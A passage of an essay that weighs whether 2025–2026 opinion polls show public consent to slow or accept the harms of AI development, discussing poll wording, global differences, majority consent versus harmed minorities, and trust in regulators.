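Häggström ends his paper by citing polls as evidence that a silent majority wants to slow the race to superintelligence. The 2026 polls support this for the United States, but they also show that the broad agreement he asks for does not exist there, because no survey in Roser's comparison found more people positive than negative. A company cannot plausibly claim that the American public has accepted the harms of today's chatbots in exchange for the benefits of transformative AI.

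But no poll described here asked people whether they would accept the harms of today's chatbots in exchange for the benefits of transformative AI. The polls asked about AI in general, which could mean chatbots, job losses, data centers or superintelligence. Someone who says AI is moving too fast might want a two-week wait before each new model or a ten-year pause. Pollsters also didn't mention that a delay might lead to deaths, which is Bostrom's reply, so the results don't show whether people who want to slow down would still want to if they considered it.

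Researchers could ask about the exchange more directly by describing a safeguard that prevents 100 deaths a year but delays new treatments by a day, then asking whether companies should adopt it. If they randomly varied the number of deaths and the length of the delay, much as Brynjolfsson and colleagues varied the amounts of money they offered, they could estimate how much delay people would accept for each life saved. The answers would still be hypothetical.

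Americans also make up only about 4% of the world's population, and people elsewhere are often less worried. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about AI, and in South Korea only 16% were. A world vote might go differently from an American one. Votes could also depend on what people stand to gain, since people in a country with few doctors have more reason to want AI medicine soon.

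Even overwhelming public support would not amount to consent from the people who are harmed. If 90% of the public accepted the deaths of some teenagers in return for faster cures, a government would have a reason to permit chatbots, but the teenagers and their parents would still not have agreed. A majority can legitimately decide many things for a minority, including speed limits that allow some deaths. Such decisions are fair only if the risks are widely shared or the people who lose out receive some protection, so public support cannot replace safeguards and compensation.

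Somebody would also have to act on the public's behalf, and most Americans doubt both the government and AI companies. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. However, 86% of people in Quinnipiac's September poll favoured independent safety standards for AI companies.
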